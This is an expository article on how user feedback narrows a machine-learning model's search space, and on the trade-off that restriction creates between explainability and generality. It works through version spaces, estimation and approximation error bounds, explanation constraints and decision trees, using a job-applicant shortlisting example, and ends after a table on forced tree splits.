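# Restricting a learner's search space with user feedback: what it does for explainability and what it costs in generality

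## What a learner searches, and how feedback narrows it

A machine-learning algorithm takes examples and returns a rule for handling new cases. Its designers fix a set of candidate rules in advance, and the algorithm searches that set for one that fits the examples well. People who know the subject can narrow the set. A doctor can name the symptoms that a diagnosis may rest on, a lawyer can object to a factor in a risk score, and a company can ask for decisions that resemble its earlier ones. The result is often easier to explain, because these restrictions remove many rules that nobody could understand. They may also remove the best rule, and an algorithm tailored to one group's restrictions may work badly for other groups.

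Any such algorithm, or learner, rests on three choices. Its search space is the set of all solutions it is able to return. For a learner that predicts, these solutions are functions from inputs to answers, and the search space then has the name hypothesis class. A score ranks the candidates, usually by their errors on the training examples. A search procedure moves through the space looking for a candidate with a good score. Chen, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *Perspectives on Incorporating Expert Feedback into Model Updates*, treat this as a minimisation, which in compact form reads:

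$$\min_{\theta \in \Theta} \; \mathcal{L}(\theta; \mathcal{D})$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of inputs $x$ with their correct answers $y$, $\theta$ is one setting of the model's adjustable numbers, and $\Theta$ is the collection of settings available to the learner. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is the score summed over all examples, where lower is better. The search procedure is whatever carries out the minimisation. The same description applies to planners and game-playing programs, with plans or policies in place of predictions.

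Suppose a company wants a program to shortlist job applicants and knows whether each one has a doctorate, publications, and industry experience. These three yes-or-no facts make eight kinds of applicant. A shortlisting rule assigns yes or no to each kind, so there are $2^8 = 256$ possible functions. Together they form the widest hypothesis class these facts allow.

A recruiter might restrict the search space by telling the learner to use only the doctorate and publications columns. The learner can then distinguish four kinds of applicant, and $2^4 = 16$ of the 256 functions remain. If the program turns down an applicant for lack of publications and the recruiter responds "this reason is wrong", the feedback acts most naturally on the score, giving a worse mark to functions that rely on publications. "Stay near our past decisions" could limit the space to rules that rarely depart from those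 decisions, or give a worse score to rules that do depart from them. It could also act on the search procedure, if the learner starts from the checklist that recruiters already use and changes it in small steps.

A hard constraint removes every solution that breaks it, while a soft constraint penalizes such solutions without ruling them out. A soft constraint replaces the loss $\mathcal{L}$ with $\mathcal{L}' = \mathcal{L} + \lambda \mathcal{R}$, where $\mathcal{R}$ measures how badly a candidate breaks the request and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. At $\lambda = 0$ the request has no effect, and at a very large $\lambda$ the constraint is nearly hard. In between, enough contrary examples outweigh the recruiter's request, which improves the result only if the recruiter, rather than the examples, is mistaken. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice et al., 2026)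 makes the same distinction for models that people are meant to understand. A penalty during training works with any model but only encourages the desired property, whereas a model whose structure enforces the property has it on every input, including inputs unlike any in the training data.

### Why some restriction is unavoidable

A learner with no restriction cannot generalise. Suppose it searches all 256 shortlisting functions, and past decisions cover seven of the eight kinds of applicant without contradiction. Two functions fit those decisions. They differ only on the eighth kind, and the examples give no reason to prefer either. If the decisions cover fewer kinds, exactly half of the functions that fit still return yes for any kind not yet seen.

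Tom Mitchell argued in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980) that a learner needs a bias to choose between generalisations that are all consistent with its training examples. Gordon and Desjardins (1995) quote his definition of bias as any basis for preferring one generalisation to another "other than strict consistency with the instances". This is now usually called inductive bias. The term doesn't imply prejudice, although a prejudice can serve as an inductive bias.

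*Version Spaces* (Mitchell, 1977) describes a procedure that makes the narrowing visible. The procedure keeps the set of all rules consistent with the examples so far, called the version space, and removes any rule that a new example contradicts. Mitchell discussed the method in connection with Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules in chemical spectroscopy. His later paper, *Generalization as Search* (1982), treats learning from examples in general as a search problem.

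The shortlisting example shows both the benefit and the drawback of restricting a learner. Suppose the learner can use only the $3^3 = 27$ rules that, for each of the three facts, require it, require its absence or ignore it. The company shortlists an applicant with a doctorate and publications but no experience, and rejects one who has only publications. Four rules fit both decisions, and all four require a doctorate. After two examples, the learner therefore rejects every applicant without a doctorate, including three kinds it has not seen.

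Then the company shortlists somebody who has only experience. No rule of this form fits all three decisions, so the version space is empty. Perhaps the recruiters shortlist anyone who has either experience or both a doctorate and publications. That rule is among the 256 but not the 27. *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning* (Utgoff and Mitchell, 1982) describes this failure. In an unsuitable fixed language, a concept may be impossible to describe and therefore to learn. The paper proposes a framework for extending the language automatically.

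A clerical error can also empty a version space, because every example is a hard constraint. *Generalizing Version Spaces* identifies this requirement of strict consistency as the method's fundamental limitation. Most later learners treat examples as evidence to weigh, so one mislabelled applicant slightly lowers a candidate hypothesis's score but doesn't eliminate it.

User feedback is inductive bias that a person supplies. It includes anything the person tells the learner beyond the original training labels, such as reasons, corrections, rankings, rejected rules and demonstrated decisions. As with any inductive bias, a smaller search space leaves less room for error in choosing a model from limited data (estimation error) but raises the risk that no model in the space is good enough (approximation error).

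### The first learners that people could correct

*Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (2025) traces the idea of advising a learner about features back to Croft and Das in 1990. *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (2023) describes an early decision-support tool in chemical pathology that went further and took corrections to its reasoning. For each case, the tool proposed a prediction and an explanation. A pathologist accepted both or refuted either one and supplied a correction, which the tool used to revise its rules. Over about 120 working days, a pathologist with no earlier programming skill built the entire 950-rule model this way. Both the prediction and the explanation were right in about 92% of cases. The evidence comes from one tool in one laboratory speciality, but it shows that a person can restrict a learner by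 correcting its reasons one at a time and end up with a model of useful size.

According to *Talking Back* (2025), the term "interactive machine learning" first appeared in a paper on a system in which a user and a learner built a decision tree together, so the user helped shape the rule itself. Fails and Olsen's *Interactive Machine Learning* (2003) used the term for a simpler exchange, in which the user gives feedback only as labels. In their Crayons system, a user brushes over parts of a picture to mark them as foreground or background. The program then updates its division of the whole picture, and the user brushes again where it went wrong.

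*Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) reviews several studies in which users wanted more influence over a learner than they got from labelling examples or judging its actions. In one, by Thomaz and Breazeal, users taught a simulated agent to bake a cake by rewarding or punishing what it had done. They were told that they could not indicate its next action, but some rewarded objects that they wanted it to pick up next, such as an empty bowl. When the researchers changed the interface and the algorithm to accept this guidance, the agent learned significantly better. In another study, people teaching a robot that kept asking for labels found the questions annoying, and some reported that they lost track of what they were teaching.

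### What people say when nothing limits them

Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues (2007), in *Toward Harnessing User Feedback For Machine Learning*, collected feedback on paper instead of through an interface. They took 122 messages that an Enron employee had sorted into four folders and had two standard algorithms predict the folder. An algorithm that learned if-then rules was right 75% of the time, and naive Bayes, which gave each word a weight for each folder, was right 60% of the time. Thirteen students without a background in computer science received the printed messages, each with a prediction and an explanation. The explanation was the rule that produced the prediction, a list of words that counted for and against the folder, or a similar message from the training set. The students could write, cross out and comment as they liked.

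They made 331 criticisms and suggestions about the system's reasoning. More than half (53%) were about adding or removing words as features. Another 12% were about adjusting a feature's weight, 10% about extracting features differently (by treating forms of one word alike, for instance), 5% about combining features, and 4% about using relations, such as a sender's position in the company. Most of the remaining 16% were about changing the learning algorithm itself.

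Much of what users suggest therefore enlarges the search space. The new ways of extracting, combining and relating features alone make up about a fifth of the suggestions, and the 53% includes additions as well as removals. An interface that only lets users forbid things would miss much of what they know.

Stumpf and colleagues read the suggestions and estimated that existing algorithms could absorb 27% of them without significant changes, and another 24% with somewhat more work on supplying common-sense knowledge. They did not feed the suggestions back into a learner and measure the result, so the study shows that people have much to suggest but leaves open how much of it would help. The students disagreed with the program's choice of folder on 28% of the messages. The mailbox owner's own filing showed that they were right on 22% of all messages and wrong on 6%. A learner that treats every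 correction as a hard constraint will build in those errors.

### Explainability and generality each mean several things

A system may be called explainable because a person can predict its output, follow the steps that led to it, or accept its reason as a good one. The same experiment gives separate evidence on each. To test prediction, Stumpf and colleagues gave participants a new message and asked where the program would file it. Nearly everyone succeeded with the rules and the word lists, but only 4 of 13 did with the similar-message explanations. To test whether participants could follow the reasoning, the researchers showed them a message with its folder and asked why the program had put it there. With the similar-message explanations, only three people came close to explaining it. The evidence on acceptance comes from the comments, where participants objected to words that seemed arbitrary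 to them.

A person can easily have one of these abilities without the others. A recruiter can predict and follow a rule that demands publications and still think it absurd for a sales job. Barbiero and colleagues describe a rule with a thousand conditions, each of them clear, that no human can take in as a whole. People also differ in the explanations they prefer. Of Stumpf's 13 participants, 6 preferred some explanation other than the rules, although the rules were the best understood. Explainability therefore means how well a given person can predict, follow or correct what a system does, on a stated test. A claim that a restriction "improves explainability" has no definite meaning without the person and the test.

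Generality also has several meanings. It can mean the range of functions a learner can represent, in which case we can count what a hard constraint removes, as in the fall from 256 functions to 16. It can mean the range of tasks and users that one algorithm serves. About 15% of the suggestions in the email study relied on knowledge specific to Enron, such as who its chief executive was, and someone would have to encode such knowledge again for each organisation. It can also mean the freedom to find a solution that nobody expected. A recruiter who limits the program to doctorate and publications cannot learn from it that experience is a better predictor.

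A restriction can reduce one kind of generality without reducing another. A program that accepts any list of permitted columns may work equally well for a hospital, a bank and a university, even though each list limits it to a narrow hypothesis class. Barbiero and colleagues argue that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of model design, citing a theoretical argument and interpretable language models that matched opaque equivalents. Their claim concerns the functions a model can represent. Their definition of an interpretable model depends on the user's vocabulary, so someone still has to find out which concepts a particular user has.

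### Where a piece of feedback enters

Someone, usually an engineer, must still decide how to turn a user's remark into a change in the learner. Chen and colleagues sort the options by whether the feedback changes the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, the loss $\mathcal{L}$ or the parameter space $\Theta$. They also distinguish domain-level feedback, which states something general, from observation-level feedback, which is about particular cases. Together, these distinctions give six combinations.

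An engineer can apply the same request in any of the three places. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a public official wants a project's chance of funding to rise with the population it would serve. The engineer can add or remove training examples until the data follow this pattern, add a penalty for models that violate it, or search only among models that satisfy it. Only the restricted search guarantees the pattern. Chen and colleagues say that different changes can lead to the same model, which would make the choice matter less, but they list the conditions under which this happens as an open problem.

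Feedback can narrow or widen the model space $\Theta$. If an expert edits the weights of a simple model by hand, the new space $\Theta' = \{\tilde{\theta}\}$ contains only that model, so the learner has nothing left to search. Supplying a feature that the data lacked widens the space, for example from two-dimensional models to three-dimensional ones.

The taxonomy covers supervised learning and leaves out changes to the learning algorithm, its tuning and the order of examples, although Stumpf's participants asked for some changes of this kind. Many of its methods also never received feedback from a non-technical expert. Even if a method could use a recruiter's judgement, recruiters may not be able to express that judgement in the form the method needs.

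The scope of feedback can also be unclear. "She doesn't need publications" may hold for one applicant, for one kind of post or for every post. If the learner wrongly treats a remark about one case as a general constraint, the search space shrinks for everybody. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) addresses this for language models by having the model split a user's message into components and label each as a change to default behaviour, a refinement that applies under certain conditions, or no reason to update.

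The table applies these distinctions to the recruiter. Where a request can become either kind of constraint, the engineer's choice decides which.

| What the recruiter tells the learner | What changes | Constraint it creates |
|---|---|---|
| "Use these columns" | Parameter space | Hard: every rule that reads another column goes |
| "Look at this new column as well" | Parameter space | None: the search space grows |
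| "More publications should never count against anyone" | Dataset, loss or parameter space | Soft through added examples or a penalty; hard if the learner searches only rules of that shape |
| "This reason is wrong" | Loss, or parameter space | Soft if the learner pays a penalty for using the reason; hard if the engineer deletes the feature |
| "You should have shortlisted this applicant" | Dataset | Soft in most learners; hard in a version space |
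| "Treat these two applicants alike" | Loss | Soft: a penalty for treating similar people differently |
| "Stay near our past decisions" | Dataset, loss or parameter space | Soft if distance from past decisions costs points; hard if the engineer sets a maximum distance |
| "Keep the rule short enough to read" | Loss or parameter space | Soft if length costs points; hard if the engineer caps the length |
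| "Set the weights to these values" | Parameter space | Hard: one model remains |

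## What a smaller search space gains and costs statistically

Each of the recruiter's requests changes which rule the learner returns, for better or worse. Statistical learning theory, the mathematics of learning from random samples, separates the gain from the loss by splitting a model's error into three parts.

Let $R(h)$, the risk of a rule $h$, be the probability that $h$ gives the wrong answer on a new case. The theory assumes that new cases come from the same source as the training examples. Write $\hat h$ for the rule that the learner returns, $h_{\mathcal H}$ for the rule with the lowest risk in its hypothesis class $\mathcal H$, and $R^*$ for the lowest risk that any function of the recorded inputs can reach. Then

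$$R(\hat h) \;=\; \underbrace{R^*}_{\text{unavoidable}} \;+\; \underbrace{R(h_{\mathcal H}) - R^*}_{\text{approximation error}} \;+\; \underbrace{R(\hat h) - R(h_{\mathcal H})}_{\text{estimation error}}$$

The unavoidable error arises because the records do not fully determine the company's decisions. If the company shortlisted 70% of a group of applicants whose records look exactly alike, every rule gets at least 30% of that group wrong. Approximation error is the error added by limiting the learner to a class of rules. A learner confined to the 27 simple rules cannot express "experience, or else a doctorate and publications", however many decisions it sees. Estimation error comes from choosing a rule using limited data. In *CS229 Lecture notes*, Ng gives the example of a fifth-order polynomial in the living area, which fits the prices of houses in the training set very well but which he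 does not expect to predict the prices of other houses well.

Restricting the learner to a subset $\mathcal H_I$ of $\mathcal H$ cannot lower approximation error, because every rule in the subset is also in the larger class. Approximation error stays the same if the subset keeps the best rule, or one equally good, and rises otherwise. Estimation error usually falls, because the smaller class contains fewer rules that fit the examples by chance. The restriction doesn't change unavoidable error. Only feedback that supplies new information, such as an additional column of data to use, can lower it, which is a reason to take seriously the features that Stumpf's participants wanted to add.

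### How much data a restriction is worth

For a rule chosen before seeing the data, the error rate on the training examples is a fair guide to the risk. According to the lecture notes *Some Statistical Learning Theory*, the risk of such a rule exceeds its training error on 95% of training sets by at most 0.39 with 10 examples, 0.12 with 100, 0.04 with 1,000 and 0.01 with 10,000. This guarantee doesn't cover a learned rule, because the learner picks the rule that does best on those same examples, and out of a million rules some will have a training error much lower than their risk.

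A cautious correction is to ask that no rule in the class be misleading. For a finite class of $|\mathcal H|$ rules and $n$ examples, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the training error of every rule lies within $\sqrt{(\ln|\mathcal H| + \ln(2/\delta))/(2n)}$ of its risk. The learned rule may then look better than it is by that amount, and the best rule may look worse than it is by the same amount. If the learner returns the rule with the fewest training errors, it follows that

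$$R(\hat h) - R(h_{\mathcal H}) \;\le\; 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal H| + \ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Suppose the company now records education in five bands and experience in four, which makes 20 kinds of applicant and $2^{20}$ possible shortlisting rules, slightly over a million. The recruiter asks the learner to treat two of the education bands alike and to distinguish only two levels of experience. Eight kinds remain, and $2^8 = 256$ rules. With $\delta = 0.05$ the bound gives:

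| Past decisions ($n$) | Bound for $2^{20}$ rules | Bound for $2^8$ rules | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.265 | 0.192 | 0.073 |
| 5,000 | 0.084 | 0.061 | 0.023 |
| 50,000 | 0.026 | 0.019 | 0.007 |

By this bound, the restriction helps at 500 decisions if it raises approximation error by less than about 0.073, or roughly seven extra mistakes per hundred applicants. At 50,000 decisions, it helps only if merging the bands adds less than one mistake per hundred. The bound depends on the logarithm of the class size, so removing 99.98% of the rules lowers the bound by only about a quarter.

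These figures are upper limits that hold for every possible source of applicants, so they can be far too pessimistic for a given company. Suppose the 20 kinds are equally common and the company made the same decision for 80% of the applicants of each kind. With 500 decisions, the free learner has about 25 examples of each kind and predicts the majority decision among them. It rarely gets the majority wrong, and a standard calculation puts its expected estimation error below 0.004, against a bound of 0.265. Merging the bands would then help only if it raised approximation error by less than 0.004. Even with the least favourable split within each kind, about 57 to 43, the expected estimation error is only about 0.03. In practice, as in the bound, the reduction in estimation error from merging shrinks as $n$ grows, while any rise in approximation error stays.

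### When accuracy falls, holds or rises

The same arithmetic applies if the aim of the restriction is a readable model. In *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) treat interpretability as a constraint on learning. They leave the term undefined and suppose only that somebody can sort the models in $\mathcal H$ into interpretable and uninterpretable ones. They then compare a learner that searches all of $\mathcal H$ with one that searches only the interpretable subset $\mathcal H_I$. That subset might contain decision trees up to a certain depth, or neural networks without a hidden layer. It could also contain the image classifiers for which the image regions that most influence their predictions look sensible to a group of annotators, even though nobody could write that subset down as a formula.

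The VC dimension, which can be used to compare infinite classes, is the size of the largest set of inputs on which a class can produce every possible pattern of answers. It is 20 for all the rules on the 20 kinds of applicant, and 8 after the recruiter merges the bands. If the examples far outnumber the VC dimension of the free class, its estimation error is already small, and the restriction can reduce it only slightly. Accuracy then falls unless the interpretable subset contains a nearly optimal model. With fewer examples, the reduction can be large. It may match the rise in approximation error, leaving accuracy unchanged, or exceed it, improving accuracy. The VC dimension can mislead here, because a class with a very large one may still have few effective choices on the inputs that occur in practice.

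Dziugaite and colleagues use this analysis to reconcile papers that describe a trade-off between accuracy and intelligibility, several of them in healthcare, with others that report interpretable models matching or beating opaque ones. Both findings can be right, depending on the task and the amount of data. Finding a good interpretable model is also more likely if the free class has a large Rashomon set, meaning many models whose error is close to the best.

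Restriction doesn't always reduce estimation error. If the free class contains a rule that makes no mistakes, a single error disqualifies a candidate, as in a version space. The bound on estimation error then becomes $(\ln|\mathcal H| + \ln(1/\delta))/n$, which shrinks much faster with $n$. For the million rules and 500 decisions, it is about 0.034. If merging the bands removes the perfect rule and leaves nothing close to it, the slower bound applies again, which is 0.192 for the remaining 256 rules. The recruiter's company would lose its best rule and might also need more data to find the second best. Dziugaite and colleagues describe this exception in general terms as a switch from a fast rate of convergence to a slow one.

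A more serious limitation for user feedback is that the comparison by Dziugaite and colleagues requires $\mathcal H_I$ to be chosen independently of the training examples. Interactive feedback often breaks this condition. The recruiter sees a shortlist that the learner produced from past decisions, objects to a reason, and picks a new subset in response to the same data. One can repair the finite-class bound by counting every rule that she might have kept. If she could have chosen any of 100 restrictions, each leaving 256 rules, the bound at 500 decisions is up to 0.235 instead of 0.192. With 4,096 possible restrictions, the guaranteed advantage over the million-rule class disappears. This correction is unnecessary if her objections rest on what she knew beforehand or on a separate set of cases. Dziugaite and colleagues leave the general problem of data-dependent subsets open.

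The analysis also assumes that the company's future applicants resemble its past ones. Suppose a recruitment agency used to send mostly strong candidates and then changes its practice. A rule that relies on the agency's name has low risk on past applicants but high risk on new ones. Deleting this spurious feature raises the approximation error measured on past applicants, but the restricted rule does better on new ones, and more data on past applicants would not remove that advantage. The bounds above do not include this benefit.

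Finally, a smaller space can be harder to search. One case is rules made of three alternatives, such as "a doctorate and publications, or experience and a reference, or an internal transfer". People can read such a rule, and relatively few examples are enough to single out a good one. But no algorithm can reliably find a good rule of this form in a time that grows only polynomially with the number of recorded facts, unless the problem classes RP and NP are the same, which most computer scientists doubt.

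The difficulty goes away if the learner may return a different kind of rule. Any rule with three alternatives is equivalent to a long list of conditions that must all hold, each of the form "at least one of these three facts is true". A learner that searches all such lists can quickly find one that fits error-free examples. With 20 yes-or-no facts it has to consider $(2 \times 20)^3 = 64{,}000$ conditions, so the resulting list may be too long for anyone to follow, and the learner also needs more examples because the class is larger. Requiring a readable rule here raises optimisation error, the gap between the best training error in the class and the one the search reaches, but it need not raise approximation error.

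### Restricting a model through its explanations

Dziugaite and colleagues take the acceptable subset as given. *Learning with Explanation Constraints* (Pukdee, Sam and colleagues, 2023) analyses the case where people define it by stating what a model's explanations should look like. In this framework, an explanation is any function $g(h,x)$ that turns a model $h$ and an input $x$ into a list of numbers. The paper's main example is the input gradient, which measures how much the model's score changes when each feature changes slightly. For each input, a person names a set $C(x)$ of acceptable explanations. The recruiter might accept only explanations in which the gradient is zero for an applicant's postcode, or is larger for publications than for the doctorate.

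People can annotate only some inputs, and they may be slightly wrong about those. Pukdee and colleagues therefore measure violations with a surrogate loss $\phi(h,x) \ge 0$, which is zero whenever the explanation is acceptable. Its average over all inputs is $\phi(h,\mathcal D)$, where $\mathcal D$ now stands for the source of the data. The restricted class contains the models whose average violation stays within a tolerance $\tau$:

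$$\mathcal H_{\phi,\tau} = \{\, h \in \mathcal H : \phi(h,\mathcal D) \le \tau \,\}$$

This is a hard constraint on the average, with room for exceptions on single cases. The learner receives $n$ labelled examples and $k$ inputs with explanation constraints, which need no labels. It returns the model with the fewest training errors among those whose average violation on the $k$ inputs is at most $\tau$. (Finding that model is a separate problem, for which the paper proposes an iterative training method.) Their Theorem 3.2 guarantees, with probability at least $1-\delta$, that

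$$R(\hat h) \;\le\; R(h^*_{\tau-\varepsilon_k}) \;+\; 2\,\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal H_{\phi,\tau+\varepsilon_k}) \;+\; \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4/\delta)}{n}}$$

The quantity $\varepsilon_k$ is the margin of doubt that remains because the learner checks the constraint on only $k$ inputs:

$$\varepsilon_k \;=\; \sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2k}} \;+\; 2\,\mathfrak R_k(\mathcal G)$$

$\mathfrak R$ is Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can match random labels. A class that matches them well can fit almost anything by chance. $\mathcal G$ contains the surrogate losses of all the models. A complicated constraint raises the Rademacher complexity of $\mathcal G$, so it needs more annotated inputs.

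In the main inequality, $h^*_{\tau-\varepsilon_k}$ is the best model whose true average violation is at most $\tau-\varepsilon_k$. The bound uses this stricter limit because a model closer to $\tau$ might fail the check on an unlucky sample. The complexity term uses the looser limit $\tau+\varepsilon_k$, since a model that violates the constraint by that much might still pass the check. The last term allows for an unlucky set of labelled examples.

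Without a constraint, the first term of the corresponding bound depends on the best model in all of $\mathcal H$, and the second on the complexity of $\mathcal H$. An explanation constraint therefore helps if it lowers the second term by more than it raises the first. Pukdee and colleagues point out that this benefit shrinks as labels accumulate, because the complexities of the constrained and unconstrained classes both go to zero.

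They also warn that too small a tolerance may leave a class without any good classifier, since even the best model may break the experts' constraints somewhat. The guarantee can also fail if $\tau$ is smaller than $\varepsilon_k$, because then no model is certain to pass the check and the first term is undefined. For a loss between 0 and 1, with 200 annotated inputs and $\delta = 0.05$, the square root alone makes $\varepsilon_k$ greater than 0.10. A recruiter who demands near-perfect agreement with her reasons would have to annotate many more than 200 applicants before the theorem applied.

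The constraint must also carry over from one input to another. If the acceptable explanations for one input were unrelated to those for another, satisfying the constraint on the $k$ annotated inputs would imply nothing about the rest. A rule such as "never let the postcode matter" applies to every input automatically, but "ignore the background" has no general formula for a collection of photographs, so an annotator has to outline the background in each one.

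### What an expert's weights can save

Pukdee and colleagues calculate the drop in complexity for linear models, which score an input by a weighted sum of its features. The gradient of such a model is simply its list of weights and is the same everywhere, so one annotated input settles the constraint for all of them. Suppose an expert supplies a reference list of weights, and the learner may use only models whose weights point within an angle $\tau$ of it. If the inputs spread evenly over a unit sphere in $d$ dimensions, and the weight vector has length at most $B$, their Theorem 4.1 gives

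$$\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal H_{\phi,\tau}) \;\le\; \frac{B}{\sqrt n}\left(p\,\sin\tau + \frac{1-p}{2}\right), \qquad p = \operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{\sqrt d\,\sin\tau}{\sqrt 2}\right)$$

where erf is the standard error function. The usual bound for the free class is $B/\sqrt n$, so the expression in brackets is the factor by which the constraint improves it. With $d = 100$ and an angle of 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), $p$ is about 0.953 and the factor about 0.213. The free class would need $1/0.213^2 \approx 22$ times as many labels to reach the same complexity bound.

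The improvement in the full error bound is smaller, because the bound still includes an allowance for an unlucky sample. With $B = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the free class needs only about twice as many labels as the restricted class for the same guarantee. Even that reduction requires an expert who can name 100 weights in almost exactly the same proportions as those of a good model, since an angle of 0.2 radians corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.98. If no good model lies that close to her weights, approximation error rises and may cancel the gain.

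The constraint also helps more when most inputs are nearly at right angles to the expert's direction, because many different models then remain possible and it removes more of them. When most inputs line up with that direction, the constraint adds little to what the distribution of the inputs already implies. The formula becomes unreliable at very small angles. As $\tau$ goes to zero, the factor rises towards 0.5, even though the class shrinks to rescaled copies of a single model. A direct calculation for that class at $d = 100$ gives about 0.04.

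For neural networks with one hidden layer, the conditions are stricter. Suppose the network has $m$ hidden units whose absolute output weights sum to at most $B$. Pukdee and colleagues can improve on the standard bound only if the network's gradient stays within $2B/(3m)$ of the reference gradient at almost every input. This limit is two thirds of the average absolute output weight per unit when the total is $B$, so a wide network's gradient must match the reference very closely.

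### Which decisions a small tree can reproduce

More data does not reduce approximation error, so it matters whether a readable model can come close to the right answers at all. Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024) study this for decision trees in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*. A tree reaches its answer through a series of simple yes-or-no questions from a fixed vocabulary, and its depth is the largest number of questions it can use on one case. The target can be any division of the inputs into yes and no, such as the decisions of an opaque neural network.

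They prove that for a vocabulary of finite VC dimension, exactly one of three situations holds. In the first, there is some distribution of inputs on which no tree, however deep, can exceed a certain accuracy. In the second, trees can reach any accuracy on any distribution, but no formula fixed in advance can give the depth needed for a given accuracy. In the third, a single depth is enough for every distribution and every accuracy.

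Separating the inside of a disc from the outside illustrates all three. If the tree can split only along vertical lines, it cannot separate two points that are one above the other, at any depth. If it can split along lines in any direction, it can enclose the disc in a polygon that fits as closely as desired, but the polygon needs more sides the closer the data lie to the edge. If no data fall within a thin ring around the disc, a fixed polygon drawn inside the ring classifies every point correctly. A ring one tenth as wide as the disc's radius needs 8 sides, and one a hundredth as wide needs 23.

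Surprisingly, nothing lies between the second situation and the third when the vocabulary has finite VC dimension, so no target needs a depth that grows only slowly with the required accuracy. Bressan and colleagues prove this by asking whether trees of some fixed depth $d$ can beat coin-flipping by a fixed margin on every distribution. If they cannot, then for any proposed formula for the depth, some distribution requires deeper trees. If they can, a majority vote over some fixed number $r$ of such trees gives the right answer, and joining those trees end to end makes one tree of depth at most $rd$ that takes the vote. For vocabularies of infinite VC dimension, they prove only that the depth grows no faster than the logarithm of $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error, and they do not know whether it has to grow.

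A tree of constant depth may still be too large for anyone to read, like Barbiero's rule of a thousand conditions. A constant depth also doesn't guarantee that one tree suits every level of accuracy, since the questions may have to change as the permitted error shrinks. The theorem doesn't cover how many examples or how much computation it takes to find the tree.

For user feedback, the choice of vocabulary matters more than the permitted depth. A recruiter who forbids the experience column may make an accurate rule impossible for any tree to express, however many splits on education it has. A cap on depth is less drastic if the vocabulary is good, because users can raise the cap until the tree is accurate enough.

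### What no-free-lunch theorems imply about generality

No-free-lunch theorems show that no learner does well on every conceivable task. In the earlier example with 20 kinds of applicant, if past decisions cover 10 kinds without error, 1,024 policies remain possible. These again split evenly between yes and no on each uncovered kind. Averaged over these policies, every learner is therefore wrong on half of the uncovered kinds, whether it searches all rules, follows a recruiter or guesses at random. If all kinds are equally common, its average risk is at least 25%. Every learner thus has at least that risk on some policy, even though a learner that always returns that policy would make no mistakes on it.

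A learner that can represent every function cannot be guaranteed to learn every function from a limited sample. Dziugaite and colleagues explain, in terms of the VC dimension, that if a class can produce every pattern of answers on a dataset, fitting the dataset is no evidence about new cases. If a class has finite VC dimension, the gap between the learned rule and the best rule in the class (the estimation error) goes to zero as examples accumulate, whatever the source of the data. But the best rule in the class may still be a poor one.

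The theorems' average gives equal weight to every policy, including ones few companies want, such as shortlisting applicants with two or four years of experience but rejecting those with three. A learner that handles such policies badly is no less useful to most companies, so the theorems do not show that a restricted learner serves fewer of the tasks people actually have. Real tasks share a good deal of structure, and a single restricted algorithm may do well on most of them. How many it fails on has to be determined empirically.

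Feedback can still help. In the example, the learner knows nothing about the uncovered kinds of applicant. A recruiter who says that more experience never counts against an applicant adds information that the training examples lack, and if she is right, fewer than 1,024 policies remain possible. If her advice had no connection with the company's policy, the average would stay the same. Letting each organisation set its own restrictions is therefore likely to help only those that know something true about the task.

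## Requiring particular features, rules and shapes

The most direct way to restrict a learner is to set requirements for the form of its model. A recruiter may insist that a decision tree test whether an applicant has a doctorate, correct a rule the program shows her, or demand that more experience never lower an applicant's score. Anyone can then check whether the finished model meets the requirement. How much generality the learner loses depends largely on how much of the model the requirement governs.

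### Putting a user's reason into a decision tree

*Talking Back* starts from the reasons people give for individual decisions. An expert might rate one CV as a good fit for an academic job because the candidate has a PhD and many publications, and another because of industrial experience and grant income. Such reasons apply to similar cases and can conflict elsewhere. The method turns each reason into criteria that the model must use when deciding that case. A criterion can be exact ("loan below 10,000"), give only a direction ("the number of publications is large"), or just name a feature. For the last two kinds, the learner has to find the threshold itself.

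In a decision tree, the explanation for an answer is the set of questions (splits) on the path from the root to the leaf that holds the answer. The expert's criteria must therefore appear on the path to that candidate's leaf.

How to get the user's criteria into a tree depends on how the learner builds trees. Genetic algorithms, which improve a population of trees by variation and selection, can include the requirement in the score that decides which trees survive. Learners such as ID3 and C4.5 build a tree from the root down and choose splits by how much they reduce entropy, a measure of how mixed the answers are. *Talking Back* suggests giving the user's criteria extra weight in that choice, or forcing one criterion into the root and the next into the node below it on the candidate's branch. The learner could also build its tree freely, then go up from the candidate's leaf to the nearest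 node whose cases differ on the missing criterion, insert a split on that criterion just above that node, and rebuild the tree below the split. The paper proposes these methods as a starting point and does not test them.

### What a forced feature costs

Suppose the company had 80 past applicants, ten for each combination of doctorate, publications and experience, and shortlisted exactly those with both publications and experience. An unconstrained decision tree of depth two classifies all 80 correctly. It splits on publications, then splits the applicants who have them on experience, and needs only three leaves.

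Now the recruiter requires the tree to split on doctorate at the root and keeps the depth limit, which allows one more split in each half. Each half holds 40 applicants, ten of whom the company shortlisted. If the second split is on publications, the 20 applicants in each half who have them include ten the company shortlisted and ten it rejected. The tree gets ten of those 20 wrong whichever answer it gives, and a split on experience does no better. In total, the tree is right on 60 of 80 applicants, the same number as if it rejected everyone.

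At depth three, the tree is right on all 80 again, but it has to repeat the same two splits under each value of doctorate. This gives it six leaves, twice as many for people to read. Each shortlisting leaf is now based on ten past decisions instead of 20, which makes it more vulnerable to errors in the records.

| Tree | Depth | Leaves | Right out of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No requirement | 2 | 3 | 80 |
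| Doctorate at the root, depth limit of two | 2 | up to 4 | 60 |
| Doctorate at the root, depth limit of three | 3 | 6 | 80 |
| Doctorate just above one applicant's leaf | 3 | 4 | 80 |
| Doctorate above the experience split | 3 | 5 | 80 |

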